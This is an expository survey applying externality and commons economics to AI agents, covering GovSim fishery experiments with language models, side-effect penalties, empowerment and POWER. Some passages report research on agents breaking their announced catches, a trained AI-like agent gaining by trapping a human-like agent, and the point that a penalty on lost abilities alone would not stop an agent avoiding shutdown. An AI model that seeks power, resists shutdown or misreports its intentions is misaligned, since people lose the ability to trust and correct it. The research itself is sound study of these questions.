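Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that when A harms B, economists were wrong to ask how to restrain A, because restraining A harms A. One of his examples is a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Silencing the machinery would help the doctor but harm the confectioner, so the choice was between more doctoring and more confectionery. In another example, smoke from a factory does \$100 of damage a year. The factory could prevent it for \$90, but the residents could avoid it for \$40 by moving or taking precautions, so the cheapest remedy is for the residents to act.

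The corridor shows this reciprocity. If a rule forbids A to stop in the middle cell, B gains a cell, and A loses the middle cell and its charging socket. B also restricts A just by standing in the left cell, because A can't enter it while B is there. Is it then wrong to say that A restricts B?

"A restricts B" is incomplete because it leaves out the alternative to A's behavior. Compared with A's absence, A's parking in the middle removes two of B's cells. Compared with A parked on the right, it removes one. If the starting point is A parked in the middle, A has removed nothing, and moving to the right would benefit B. Once we state the comparison, "A restricts B" is an ordinary causal claim. It can be true in one direction only, as when smoke drifts from a factory to residents, but it does not establish who ought to give way.

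That requires a baseline of entitlements, which specifies what each agent may do and what the others must leave to it. If B is entitled to a clear corridor, A's owner has to buy the right to stop there, but if A is entitled to its socket, B's owner has to pay for A to leave. Coase held that owners cannot trade these rights until someone has settled who holds them at the start. He also proposed treating land and other resources as rights to carry out a limited list of actions. The cost of using a right, in his view, is whatever others lose when its holder uses it.

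Computer systems already work much like this, since a program's permissions list the actions it may take. But permission is only part of an entitlement, because it does not ensure that the program can act. A program may have permission to write to a disk that other programs, with the same permission, have already filled. No program has broken a rule, and no rule determines whose data should be removed.

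### A market for every side effect

Arrow's explanation of why direct effects cause waste is that nobody can buy or sell them. To show this, he considered an economy of $n$ people and $m$ goods in which everyone's utility may depend on everyone's consumption. He then treated each effect as a separate commodity. Let $x_{jik}$ be person $i$'s consumption of good $k$ as it affects person $j$. With three people and two goods, this gives $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ commodities. In an efficient allocation, their prices satisfy

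$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{jik} = q_k$$

where $p_{jik}$ is the price for the effect on person $j$ and $q_k$ is the price of good $k$ itself. Person $i$ is like a producer who uses up one unit of the good and turns out a joint product for each person affected. Harmful effects have negative prices. If a good costs 4 and each unit does 3 worth of harm to a neighbor, $i$ should stop consuming when one more unit is worth 7 to $i$, because $7 - 3 = 4$. Without a market for the harm, $i$ continues until one more unit is worth only 4.

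With all these markets in place, the usual theorems apply again. Arrow gave two reasons why the markets tend not to exist. First, sellers must be able to exclude people who don't pay, which is technically impossible with clean air. Second, each market has exactly one buyer and one seller, so there is no competition to push the price to an efficient level. He illustrated the second reason with a lighthouse that only one ship can see at a time. The keeper could easily exclude a ship that refused to pay by switching off the light, but the two would still have to haggle over the price.

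The resources that robots and programs share are more like the lighthouse than like clean air, because access to them can be denied. A scheduler can lock a corridor, and a server can refuse a request. But if A and B are the only robots that want the middle cell, a market for it has only two participants, and either might hold out for a better deal.

In *Externality, Convexity and Institutions*, Papandreou takes Arrow's idea to its conclusion and treats "externality" as a synonym for a missing market or a missing property right. The phrase "market for externalities" is then misleading, because once the market exists the externality is gone. On this view, a warehouse that charged robots the right price for floor space would have no externality in its corridor, even though B would still be unable to pass. Externality is thus narrower than coupling, since it depends on institutions as well as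 on what the agents can physically do to each other.

### The field that nobody plants

David Starrett found in 1972 that these markets can fail even when everyone can trade in them. We can see the problem by adapting one of Coase's examples. A farmer grows a crop worth \$12 at a cost of \$10, for a gain of \$2. Suppose that each steer from the neighboring ranch destroys \$1 of the crop. With one steer the farmer gains \$1, and with two the farmer gains nothing. With more than two, planting would lose money, so the farmer leaves the field bare and further steers do no damage.

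The farmer's options are therefore not convex. The farmer can gain \$2 with no steers, or zero with four steers. Convexity would require that a gain of \$1 with two steers also be possible, but with two steers the farmer gains nothing.

Now let the farmer sell the rancher the right to graze steers on the field, at 10 cents each.

| Rights sold | Gain from the crop | Income from rights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
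| 0 | \$2.00 | \$0.00 | \$2.00 |
| 1 | \$1.00 | \$0.10 | \$1.10 |
| 2 | \$0.00 | \$0.20 | \$0.20 |
| 20 | \$0.00 | \$2.00 | \$2.00 |
| 100 | \$0.00 | \$10.00 | \$10.00 |

Beyond 20 rights, the farmer does better by giving up the crop and selling as many as possible. This holds at any positive price, although the turning point differs. At a price of zero, the farmer would sell none and the rancher would want many, so no price makes supply equal demand.

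One reply is that a field can hold only so many steers. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution to the problem*, attribute the failure to the way Arrow's markets are set up, not to externalities as such. Their alternative, as Murty (2006) explains in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, is to treat the capacity of land, air or water to absorb harm as a limited resource and let people trade shares in it. Murty accepts this for resources in fixed supply but argues that the problem remains for by-products, such as pollution, that firms can keep adding to.

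A limit does not always help either. If the field holds ten steers, the farmer sells no rights below 20 cents and all ten above it. At exactly 20 cents, selling none or all ten brings in \$2, and selling only some brings in less. A rancher who wants five rights at that price cannot buy them. Boyd and Conley's solution is for economies that are otherwise convex, and an economy with a victim who can shut down may not be.

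Space in a corridor and memory on a server are in fixed supply, so unlimited sales are not a problem there. The shutdown problem still applies, and it affects measurement as well as markets. Suppose the designers charge each robot for the cells its arrival takes from B. If A parks in the middle first, it pays for two cells. A third robot, C, then parks on the right and pays for none, since B could not get there anyway. If C arrives first, C and A pay for one cell each, although the final positions are the same. A charge based on the extra harm at each step falls to zero once B is completely blocked.

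### How far artificial agents fit

The well-being half of the definition is harder to apply to artificial agents than to households, because it requires someone whose well-being is at stake. A warehouse robot may have no well-being apart from its owner's, so the loss to count is the delay to the owner. If one company owns both robots, it bears the loss from B's delay and gets the benefit of A's charging, and no outsider is harmed. If A's program still ignores B, the company has an internal coordination failure. The possibilities half transfers more easily, because economists have always applied it to firms, which have no well-being of their own.

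An artificial agent's designer chooses its tastes, whereas Arrow treats tastes, like technology, as unchanged when the economic system changes. If B's designer deletes every errand beyond the left cell, A's parking no longer lowers B's reward, though B can reach no more cells than before. A designer could also exaggerate B's need to win priority, as tripling agent 2's cost did in the pool, or write an objective that counts the existence of other programs as a loss. Arrow raised a version of this last problem for people, asking whether everything an individual cares about in others' behavior should count as an externality, and left the question open. Because designers can rewrite objectives, a change in reward is poor evidence of harm unless we also know what the agent can still do and whose interests its objective serves.

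Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply the term directly to AI in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They use "systemic externalities" to mean effects of interacting systems that no single system's objective accounts for. They imagine an evening in 2027 when three competing reservation systems, each doing what its designers asked, have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, prices surge, and hundreds of people cannot get a meal although tables are empty.

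This usage is looser than the economists'. A phantom booking that keeps a table from another diner is a direct externality. The surge in prices is a pecuniary one, but the usual argument that price effects cancel out does not apply, because the prices respond to demand that does not exist. The scenario is invented, so it does not show how often such things happen, but it illustrates another limit of the theory, which assumes that both parties can be identified. Arrow defines each commodity partly by who acts and who is affected, and Coase's farmer knows whose cattle are in the field. Here, a diner who finds no table cannot tell which of the three systems took it, and the systems have no list of the diners they kept out.

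## When does the coupling become a commons problem?

In the cases so far, one agent has mostly restricted another, as when a parked robot blocks a corridor. When several agents draw on the same resource, each may restrict all the others at once. A resource is a *common-pool resource* if its use is *rival*, meaning that each unit one user takes leaves less for the rest, and *exclusion* is difficult, meaning that users cannot easily keep one another out. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives fisheries, groundwater, pastures and access to geosynchronous orbit as examples.

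Broadcasters can't easily exclude listeners from a radio weather forecast, but one listener takes nothing from another. People can enjoy a *public good* like this without paying, so the usual problem is that too little of it exists, whereas the usual problem with a common pool is that users take too much. An irrigation canal has both problems, because water that one farmer takes is unavailable to the others, and upkeep benefits every farmer along the canal, including those who never help.

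Whether a user can be excluded from a resource often depends on rules. Ten programs that share one access key to a paid service have a common pool, because the service can't distinguish them. If each had its own key, the operator could cut off one and leave the other nine running.

A commons also differs from a one-way externality in that its users harm each other. If a factory pollutes the water of a farm downstream, the farm can pay the factory to stop, but it does the factory no harm that it could offer to reduce in exchange. If two factories draw clean water from the same stretch of river and pollute it for each other, each could accept a limit in return for the other's.

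In a commons problem, every user makes a sensible choice, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all shown restraint. Scarcity alone does not create this problem. The two agents at the ten-unit pool had only a problem of division, because no change could have helped both.

### A resource that loses value as people use it

Suppose each unit taken from a resource is worth $12 - X$, where $X$ is the total that all users take. Fish become harder to find as more boats go out, and a server slows down as more programs run on it. A user who takes $x_i$ then earns

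$$x_i(12 - X)$$

The users together earn $X(12 - X)$, which reaches its maximum of 36 where $12 - 2X = 0$, at $X = 6$. But user $i$ does best where $12 - X - x_i = 0$. The left-hand sides differ by $X - x_i$, which is what the other users lose when user $i$ adds one unit, since it lowers the value of every unit they hold by 1. User $i$ has no reason to count this loss.

With $n$ selfish users, each takes $12/(n+1)$ in equilibrium.

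| Users | Each takes | Total use | Each earns | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Two users who took 3 each would earn 18 apiece. If one took 4 instead, that user would earn 20 and the other 15. The other would then do better by also taking 4, earning 16 instead of 15. Both would then earn 16, less than the 18 they would have earned by taking 3 each.

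A single user wastes nothing, because that user bears the whole loss from overuse. With two users the waste is modest, 4 out of a possible 36, but with eleven it rises to 25.

### Open access and common property

In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon used a model of a fishery to explain why fishermen could work a rich fishing ground and stay poor. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that competition under *open access*, where nobody owns or regulates the resource, eliminates the surplus that coordinated use would have preserved.

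The table shows how this happens if taking part costs each user 1. With ten users, each earns about 1.19, so an eleventh has a reason to join. With eleven, each earns exactly 1. Total earnings then equal total costs, at 11, so nobody benefits from the resource.

Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* made this kind of failure famous. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) challenged the idea that it was inevitable. She and her colleagues found that communities could sustain shared resources through monitoring, sanctions that start small and increase, and governance at several levels. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) highlights her finding that communities also use *boundary rules*, which determine who may harvest and sometimes in what order.

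Boundary rules distinguish *common property*, in which a defined group holds the resource and can exclude outsiders, from open access. Hardin's argument applies most directly to open access. In the model, a rule that admits only two users preserves earnings of 32, but the two still take 8 units instead of 6. To earn 4 more by taking 6, they also need an enforceable limit on how much they take.

Suppose they agree to take 3 each. Either could then gain at most 2.25 by cheating and taking 4.5. A fine above 2.25 removes the temptation if they detect every breach, but if they detect only half, the fine has to exceed 4.5. Monitoring and sanctions can therefore partly substitute for each other.

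### A stock that has to regrow

In the static model, overuse does no lasting damage. In a fishery it can, because the fish caught this month cannot breed. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that includes a simple fishery. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that capacity. Five fishermen can therefore take 10 tons each every month, or 600 tons a year in total. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

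If they take 60 tons in the first month and 50 a month after that, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons, the third with 60 and the fourth with 20. They take those 20, which ends the fishery after a total catch of 180 tons. One month's excess of 10 tons has left no fish to catch in any later month, and no later restraint by anyone can bring them back.

They could have repaired the damage by catching only 30 tons in the second month, which would have returned the lake to 100. But suppose one fisherman took the extra 10 tons and all five shared the later reduction of 20 equally. He would gain 10 tons and give up 4, while the other four would gain nothing and give up 16 between them.

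However, a selfish user who expects to depend on the lake for years may do best by holding back. In the theoretical work that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review, selfish users deplete a regrowing resource if they are impatient enough, but can preserve it if they give future catches enough weight.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Perolat and colleagues let twelve artificial agents learn to harvest apples in a simple video game. Each agent learned independently, by reinforcement learning, to increase its own apple count. An empty spot regrew an apple with a probability of 10% per step if more than four apples remained nearby, 1% if one or two did, and zero if none did.

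A single agent on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably. Twelve agents on a larger map did well at first, while they were still moving at random. After about 900 rounds of play, they had become efficient enough to strip the map before the apples could regrow. At the worst point, the group collected less than half as many apples per round as it had when its members moved at random.

The harvest recovered after about 1,500 rounds because the agents learned to hit competitors with a beam that removed them from the game for 25 steps. This left fewer agents harvesting at any time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' harvesting was much less sustainable.

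The beam served more to exclude other agents than to punish them for taking too much. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents had it. That agent drove the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than they did, while the others generally depleted the rest of the map. On maps with walled regions that were easy to defend, the agents' harvests also became more unequal.

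Danassis and colleagues found a gentler solution in a simulated fishery with up to 64 learning agents. The agents could see only their own past actions and earnings. When the researchers added a common signal, a repeating number like a date that was unrelated to the fish, the agents learned to take turns and leave fallow periods. Their combined earnings rose by 258% on average.

### Language models at a shared lake

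Piatti and colleagues had five copies of a large language model manage fishing on a lake in the GovSim simulation for twelve months. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, the simulation published the results, and the agents discussed them. Two other scenarios applied the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river. The researchers ran each model five times in each scenario and counted how often the resource lasted the full year.

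The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs. Claude-3 Opus succeeded in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, but eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison never succeeded. Several of the weaker models ended every run with exactly 20 units per agent, which means the five agents had emptied the resource in the first month.

Among the four models that succeeded in more than 10% of runs, agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22% more than agents that could. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. The resource also lasted four months longer on average when Piatti and colleagues told each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a given amount. That reminder gave the agents no new reason to care about one another, so they had probably failed in part because they had not worked out the consequences.

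The agreements were fragile. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

### What changed with newer models?

The closest recent comparison is *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on the same kind of lake. When the agents could talk to each other but not make laws, at least one was still fishing after twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs. The thirteen models of 2024 had an average success rate of about 13%.

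This apparently large improvement may partly reflect differences between the tasks. Rehm used only a fishery, which was the easiest scenario in 2024. Each agent also needed 7 units a round and had to leave for good if it could not cover a shortfall from savings. This requirement makes the game harsher, but it also gives the agents a target safely below the sustainable catch of 10. The rate was 52.5% by Rehm's stricter measure, which requires that no agent starves.

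The newer agents did much worse when the lake shrank. When its capacity fell to 65 units, they got through all twelve rounds without starvation in only 5% of runs. When it fell to 56, they never did, but the lake could then supply only 28 of the 35 units the agents needed each round. Restraint could not have fed them all indefinitely, so this last result is poor evidence of selfishness.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues provide a better test of scarcity, because they checked that preserving the resource was possible. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared a store of renewable energy, and each was instructed to maintain its own electricity supply. The copies could reduce their demand but could not communicate. When demand was no higher than the store's maximum rate of renewal, all three models preserved the store. When demand was 10% or 20% higher,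 all three drew the store down too far and were worse off later as a result.

The researchers then calculated that patient, selfish users in the same situation would have sustained the store. The agents behaved more like users who gave later rounds less weight. Their selfish instructions therefore do not fully explain the depletion, since following them well would have prevented it.

Rehm's agents could talk in every condition and Bracale Syrnikov's in none, so neither experiment can show whether talk explains the better results. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that in simpler two-choice games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, communication reduced agents' rate of switching actions from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised their payoffs.

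But agents don't always do what they announce, and they can break a promise out of caution as well as greed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a game in which three agents lose the lake if their total catch exceeds 9 fish. In one decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of 0 and took 5, reasoning that the others had left enough room. In another, it announced 2 and took 0 because it did not trust the others' reported total.

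Agents can also coordinate without messages. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed communication from GovSim and compared two ways of prompting. Agents that tried to predict one another had a combined gain of 207, compared with 400 for agents that worked out a division of labor from the situation and their publicly known roles. Common knowledge of who should do what partly replaced communication, as the repeating number did in Danassis's fishery, but it would not stop an agent that knew its share and wanted more.

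The evidence for sanctions is weaker. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish one another in a public goods game, but this did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Rehm let agents write and vote on laws in the form of computer code, including catch limits, penalties and the exile of members. On the lake with ample fish, the rate of survival without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

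Across all three versions of the lake, agents approved 35.4% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of laws imposing exile, the harshest sanction, when a preview named the agent who would have to leave. Whether a sanction passes can depend more on how the ballot presents it than on what it does. In a separate test, Rehm showed voters variants of one exile law, which passed 8.3% of the time when the preview named a victim and 54.7% when the removal would take effect only later.

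Leadership had a larger reported effect. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim and made the regrowth rate random. Candidates proposed policies, and the winner guided the group but could not force anyone to obey. Survival time rose by 128.6% and the total harvest measure by 55.4%. The leader also received every agent's true catch and wrote a report on it, so some of the improvement may have come from monitoring.

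### A commons in which nobody could harm anybody

All these results assume that the agents are coupled. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that language models trained to predict text have nothing at stake in the social situations they simulate. To explore this, they ran 540 agents in groups of four that shared a stock of materials, in a setting adapted from GovSim. They reported that their environment contained no commons dilemma.

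The stock began at 200 units, and each agent could request up to 36 units in each of eight periods. The program always granted requests in full, even when the stock had run out. The stock's level did not enter any agent's payoff. The program was supposed to remove all the agents if the stock stayed at zero, but it added 30 units whenever the stock was empty, so this could never happen. As a result, no agent's requests could affect another agent.

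None of the 135 groups suffered a collapse, and in two of the three conditions every group of Claude agents finished with exactly 30 units in stock. That final stock does not show that the agents coordinated, because scripted agents that always requested the maximum reached the same 30 units within two periods.

In one condition, each agent had a private reserve of 50 units and lost 20 each period, so it needed to request at least 13.75 on average to survive. Between 22% and 32% of these agents, depending on the model, ran out because they requested too little. They held back for the group's sake, even though this could not help the group. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents responded to the dilemma in the description instead of the payoffs in the program, but accept that other explanations are possible.

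GovSim does not share this experiment's flaw, because its agents cannot catch fish that don't exist and a collapse is permanent. But the flaw shows that a falling stock, cautious agents and a story about a shared resource are not enough to establish a commons.

### How to check for real coupling

The most direct way to check whether an agent's outcome depends on the others is to fix its behavior and change theirs. Suppose an agent on the GovSim lake asks for 10 tons a month. If the other four do the same, it catches 120 tons in a year. If each of the others asks for 20, the lake is empty after two months and the agent has at most 20 tons. In Downes's environment, an agent that requests 15 units in each of eight periods receives 120, whether the others request nothing or the maximum.

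This check detects coupling, but a commons problem also requires a conflict between individual and group interests. The experimenter can test for that conflict by letting one agent take more while the others take the same amount as before, and then letting every agent take more. In a commons problem, the agent that takes more alone benefits, but all the agents are worse off when they all take more. In Downes's environment, an agent with a reserve could always take more without harming anyone.

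Whether a resource is at risk of collapse must be tested separately, because it may survive even if nobody holds back. Danassis and colleagues calculated, for their fishery, how large the natural stock must be for the fish to survive when every agent harvests at full effort. Above that size, survival doesn't show that the agents held back. The agents may still be coupled, since heavy fishing keeps the stock low and makes each day's effort less productive. For their own design, Downes and colleagues propose capping requests at what is in stock and removing the automatic refill so that the stock can collapse.

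When agents learn complicated behavior, simple scripts may not represent what they do. Perolat and colleagues sorted their trained agents into those that used the beam and those that did not, and measured how each type's harvest changed with the mix. After 3,000 rounds of training, an agent harvested more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group did best when seven of the twelve agents did not use it. If each type's harvest had been the same in every mix, that would have suggested that the other agents' choice of behavior did not affect it.

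## Do agents with unrelated goals still restrict one another?

A fishery has a commons problem because all its users want fish. Robots A and B in the three-cell corridor had unrelated errands, but A's parking still left B with only one of its three cells. This could have been chance, since a different errand might have taken A out of B's way. To find out whether agents with unrelated goals *tend* to restrict one another, we have to consider many possible goals at once. This requires a measure of lost options that does not depend on an agent's current errand.

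### From reachable states to achievable goals

Several such measures come from research on *side effects*, the changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. A crude one asks only whether the agent can get back to the state it would otherwise have been in. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this measure treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred, because the original state is gone in both cases. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, averages the loss over all states:

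$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the *baseline*, the state we compare it with. $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $x$. Each step the agent needs to reach $x$ multiplies the value by a discount factor, and the value is 0 if the agent can never reach $x$.

We can apply the formula to B's position in the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9. If A is absent, the three cells have reachabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If A is parked in the middle, they are 1, 0 and 0, so the average loss is $(0.9 + 0.81)/3 = 0.57$. Without discounting, the average loss is ⅔, the share of cells B can no longer reach.

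Krakovna and colleagues note that this measure accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for other losses along the way, so a state one step away counts as easily reachable even if that step does severe damage. They also note that it gives every state the same weight. If one of B's lost cells contained the only charging socket, losing it would count no more than losing an empty cell.

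Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, starts with a set of reward functions, each representing something the agent might be asked to do. It then penalises an action $a$ by how much it changes the agent's ability to do each of them, compared with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

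$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent can expect under reward function $i$ after taking action $a$. The designer chooses how heavily the penalty counts against the task. (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting this weight while the agent runs.)

The reward functions can be random. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. Five random reward functions were enough to make it take a different route. None of the five was likely to involve crates in corners, so Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. This is one reason to expect conflict between agents with unrelated goals, since an agent that blocks a corridor hinders nearly any task that requires others to pass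 through it.

Both measures describe the acting agent's own future, so they are unreliable guides to its effect on others. A can drive out of the middle cell at any time, so undiscounted relative reachability gives A no penalty for parking there, even though B cannot undo it. To detect the externality, we have to calculate the measure for B.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word, as an agent's average achievable value over many possible goals. Suppose each cell in the corridor is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to B, depending on B's errand, and B goes to the best cell it can reach. The best of $n$ amounts averages $n/(n+1)$, which is ¾ with three cells, ⅔ with two and ½ with one. Losing the first cell therefore lowers B's POWER by 1/12, and losing the second lowers it by twice as much, although a count of cells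 would treat the two losses as equal.

POWER measures the average value of a position, but it doesn't predict what an agent in that position will do. The same paper gives an example in which an action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be the best action, because it would be a detour for many goals.

### Empowerment in bits

Empowerment measures influence instead of value. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is roughly how much an observer could learn about the agent's action from the outcome.

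Suppose an agent has four actions and is equally likely to take each. If they lead to four distinct states, the outcome reveals exactly which action it took, which is worth $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of those states merge, the merged state has a probability of ½ and the other two have ¼ each. The information is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

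If all four actions lead to the same state, the outcome reveals nothing and the agent has 0 bits.

Channel capacity is the most information that any mix of actions can give. In the merged case, the agent could take each of the two redundant actions half as often as each of the others, which would make the three outcomes equally likely and give $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Many experiments skip this maximisation and use *effective empowerment*, the information under the agent's given mix of actions.

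Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions, and the shortcut, effective empowerment, clearly has this problem. A robot with three equally likely moves to three different cells has an effective empowerment of 1.58 bits. If we add a second button for one of the moves, and the robot presses all four buttons equally often, its effective empowerment falls to 1.5 bits, although it can still do everything it could before. The capacity would stay at 1.58 bits.

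Empowerment can capture losses that reachability does not. Suppose B chooses between two rooms, and another agent overrides half of B's choices with a coin toss. B then ends up in its chosen room 75% of the time. It can still get into either room by trying again, so its undiscounted reachability is unchanged, but its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.19 bits per choice.

Empowerment counts outcomes regardless of what they are. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The number of things one can do with the belt may not change, so empowerment need not fall even though the sushi is gone.

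Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) make a stronger version of this objection in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They compare empowerment with a measure built from a person's chances of attaining each of a range of goals. For example, four buttons might open four doors until someone rewires them so that each opens the wrong door. The buttons still have four distinct outcomes, so empowerment is still 2 bits, but a person who goes by the old labels never gets the right door. In simulations of randomly generated environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

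The researcher also has to decide which part of the future counts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this choice into the definition as a "sensor" that selects the components an agent seeks to control. If the sensor selects only B's position, another agent can break B's lamp without disempowering B.

### Compared with what?

We need a baseline to turn any of these quantities into a loss. Whether A restricts B depends on what A would otherwise have done, as the dispute over Coase's reciprocal harms showed. Choosing a baseline is harder when the world also changes by itself and other agents act in it.

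A side-effect penalty can compare the current state with the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Nobody can restore the sushi once the person eats it, so an agent penalized for states that can no longer be reached has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. In their experiments, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline removed the dish and prevented the person from eating it, even though the penalty was meant to preserve options.

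If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the person gets to eat, because that would have happened anyway. But suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt and break. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

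Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoids both problems. To catch delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on a conveyor belt, the agent must also simulate what follows. Doing nothing may still be a poor standard. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent drives a car with coffee in it along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

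*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one agent's power over another as the amount by which the other's expected reward would fall if the first spent a single step trying to harm it as much as possible. If every action open to the first agent lowers the second's reward by exactly 10, the first has no power over the second by this definition, even though the second would be better off by 10 if the first did not exist. Likewise, a robot that has broken down in a corridor has no power over the robots it is blocking.

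We must also choose whether to count only losses in ability or gains as well. Turner and colleagues penalise both, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off, which preserves abilities it would otherwise lose. But when we measure what A does to B, counting gains as harm would penalise A for opening a door that B could not open.

### Two agents in a maze

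Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used POWER to study two agents with unrelated goals. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different final goals will often find the same intermediate things useful, such as resources or a central position. Their agents, H and A, represent a human and a powerful AI and share a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells.

The researchers drew many random reward functions for each agent, independently of the other's, so the agents' goals were unrelated. H first learned the best policy for each of its reward functions while A moved at random. The researchers then froze those policies and trained A to do as well as possible against them. They calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

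| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even when the agents can share a cell and so cannot block each other. In those cases, they affect each other only through the rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo drew a separate random reward for each pair of positions, so H's reward for standing in any given cell changes when A moves, and vice versa.

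A's freedom then hurts H because H has to choose a move without knowing where A will go. Suppose H has two possible moves. If A can go to only one cell, H compares two random rewards between 0 and 1, and the better one averages 0.67. If A might go to either of two cells, each of H's moves is worth the average of two such rewards, and the better move is worth only 0.62 on average. In the maze, the short-sighted H had a POWER of 0.680 when A stood in a corridor cell, but only 0.653 when A stood at a junction, although H was in the same cell both times.

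H's freedom has little effect on A, because A has learned to exploit H's fixed policies. So junctions are good for a short-sighted A and bad for H, which makes the correlation negative. When the agents are far-sighted, central cells have a similar effect.

This weakens the result for agents that can share a cell. Their goals are statistically independent, but every goal depends partly on the other agent's position. If each agent's goal depended only on its own position, H's POWER would depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's cell, so the correlation across all 961 pairs of positions would be exactly zero. The −0.54 and −0.32 therefore come from a coupling built into the rewards, which a delivery robot would not have if its goal didn't depend on where most other robots are.

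If the agents cannot share a cell, they can physically block each other, which has opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Two short-sighted agents standing next to each other each lose a move, so both have less POWER there. In the position where A is right beside H, H's POWER falls from 0.680 to 0.640. Since both agents do better apart, their interests overlap slightly, and the correlation rises from −0.54 to −0.45.

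For far-sighted agents it falls from −0.32 to −0.45 because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. H has little POWER in two cells of this corridor when A is close enough to block the exit. A's POWER is highest in exactly those situations, including one where A is still two steps from blocking H in. The advantage appeared abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9, although Harris and simonsdsuo report this only anecdotally.

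In the three-cell corridor, A gained nothing from B's confinement and was there only for the socket. Here, confining H appears to benefit A directly, presumably because A's rewards depend on where H is, and H cannot move the pair out of a state A values if it cannot leave. The blocking result therefore also depends partly on how the researchers drew the rewards. A version in which each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell would show how much of the result comes from blocking alone.

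Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. H also has no chance to adapt to the trained A. A human who had been trapped in the corridor once would probably avoid it afterwards, but H's policies date from when A moved at random.

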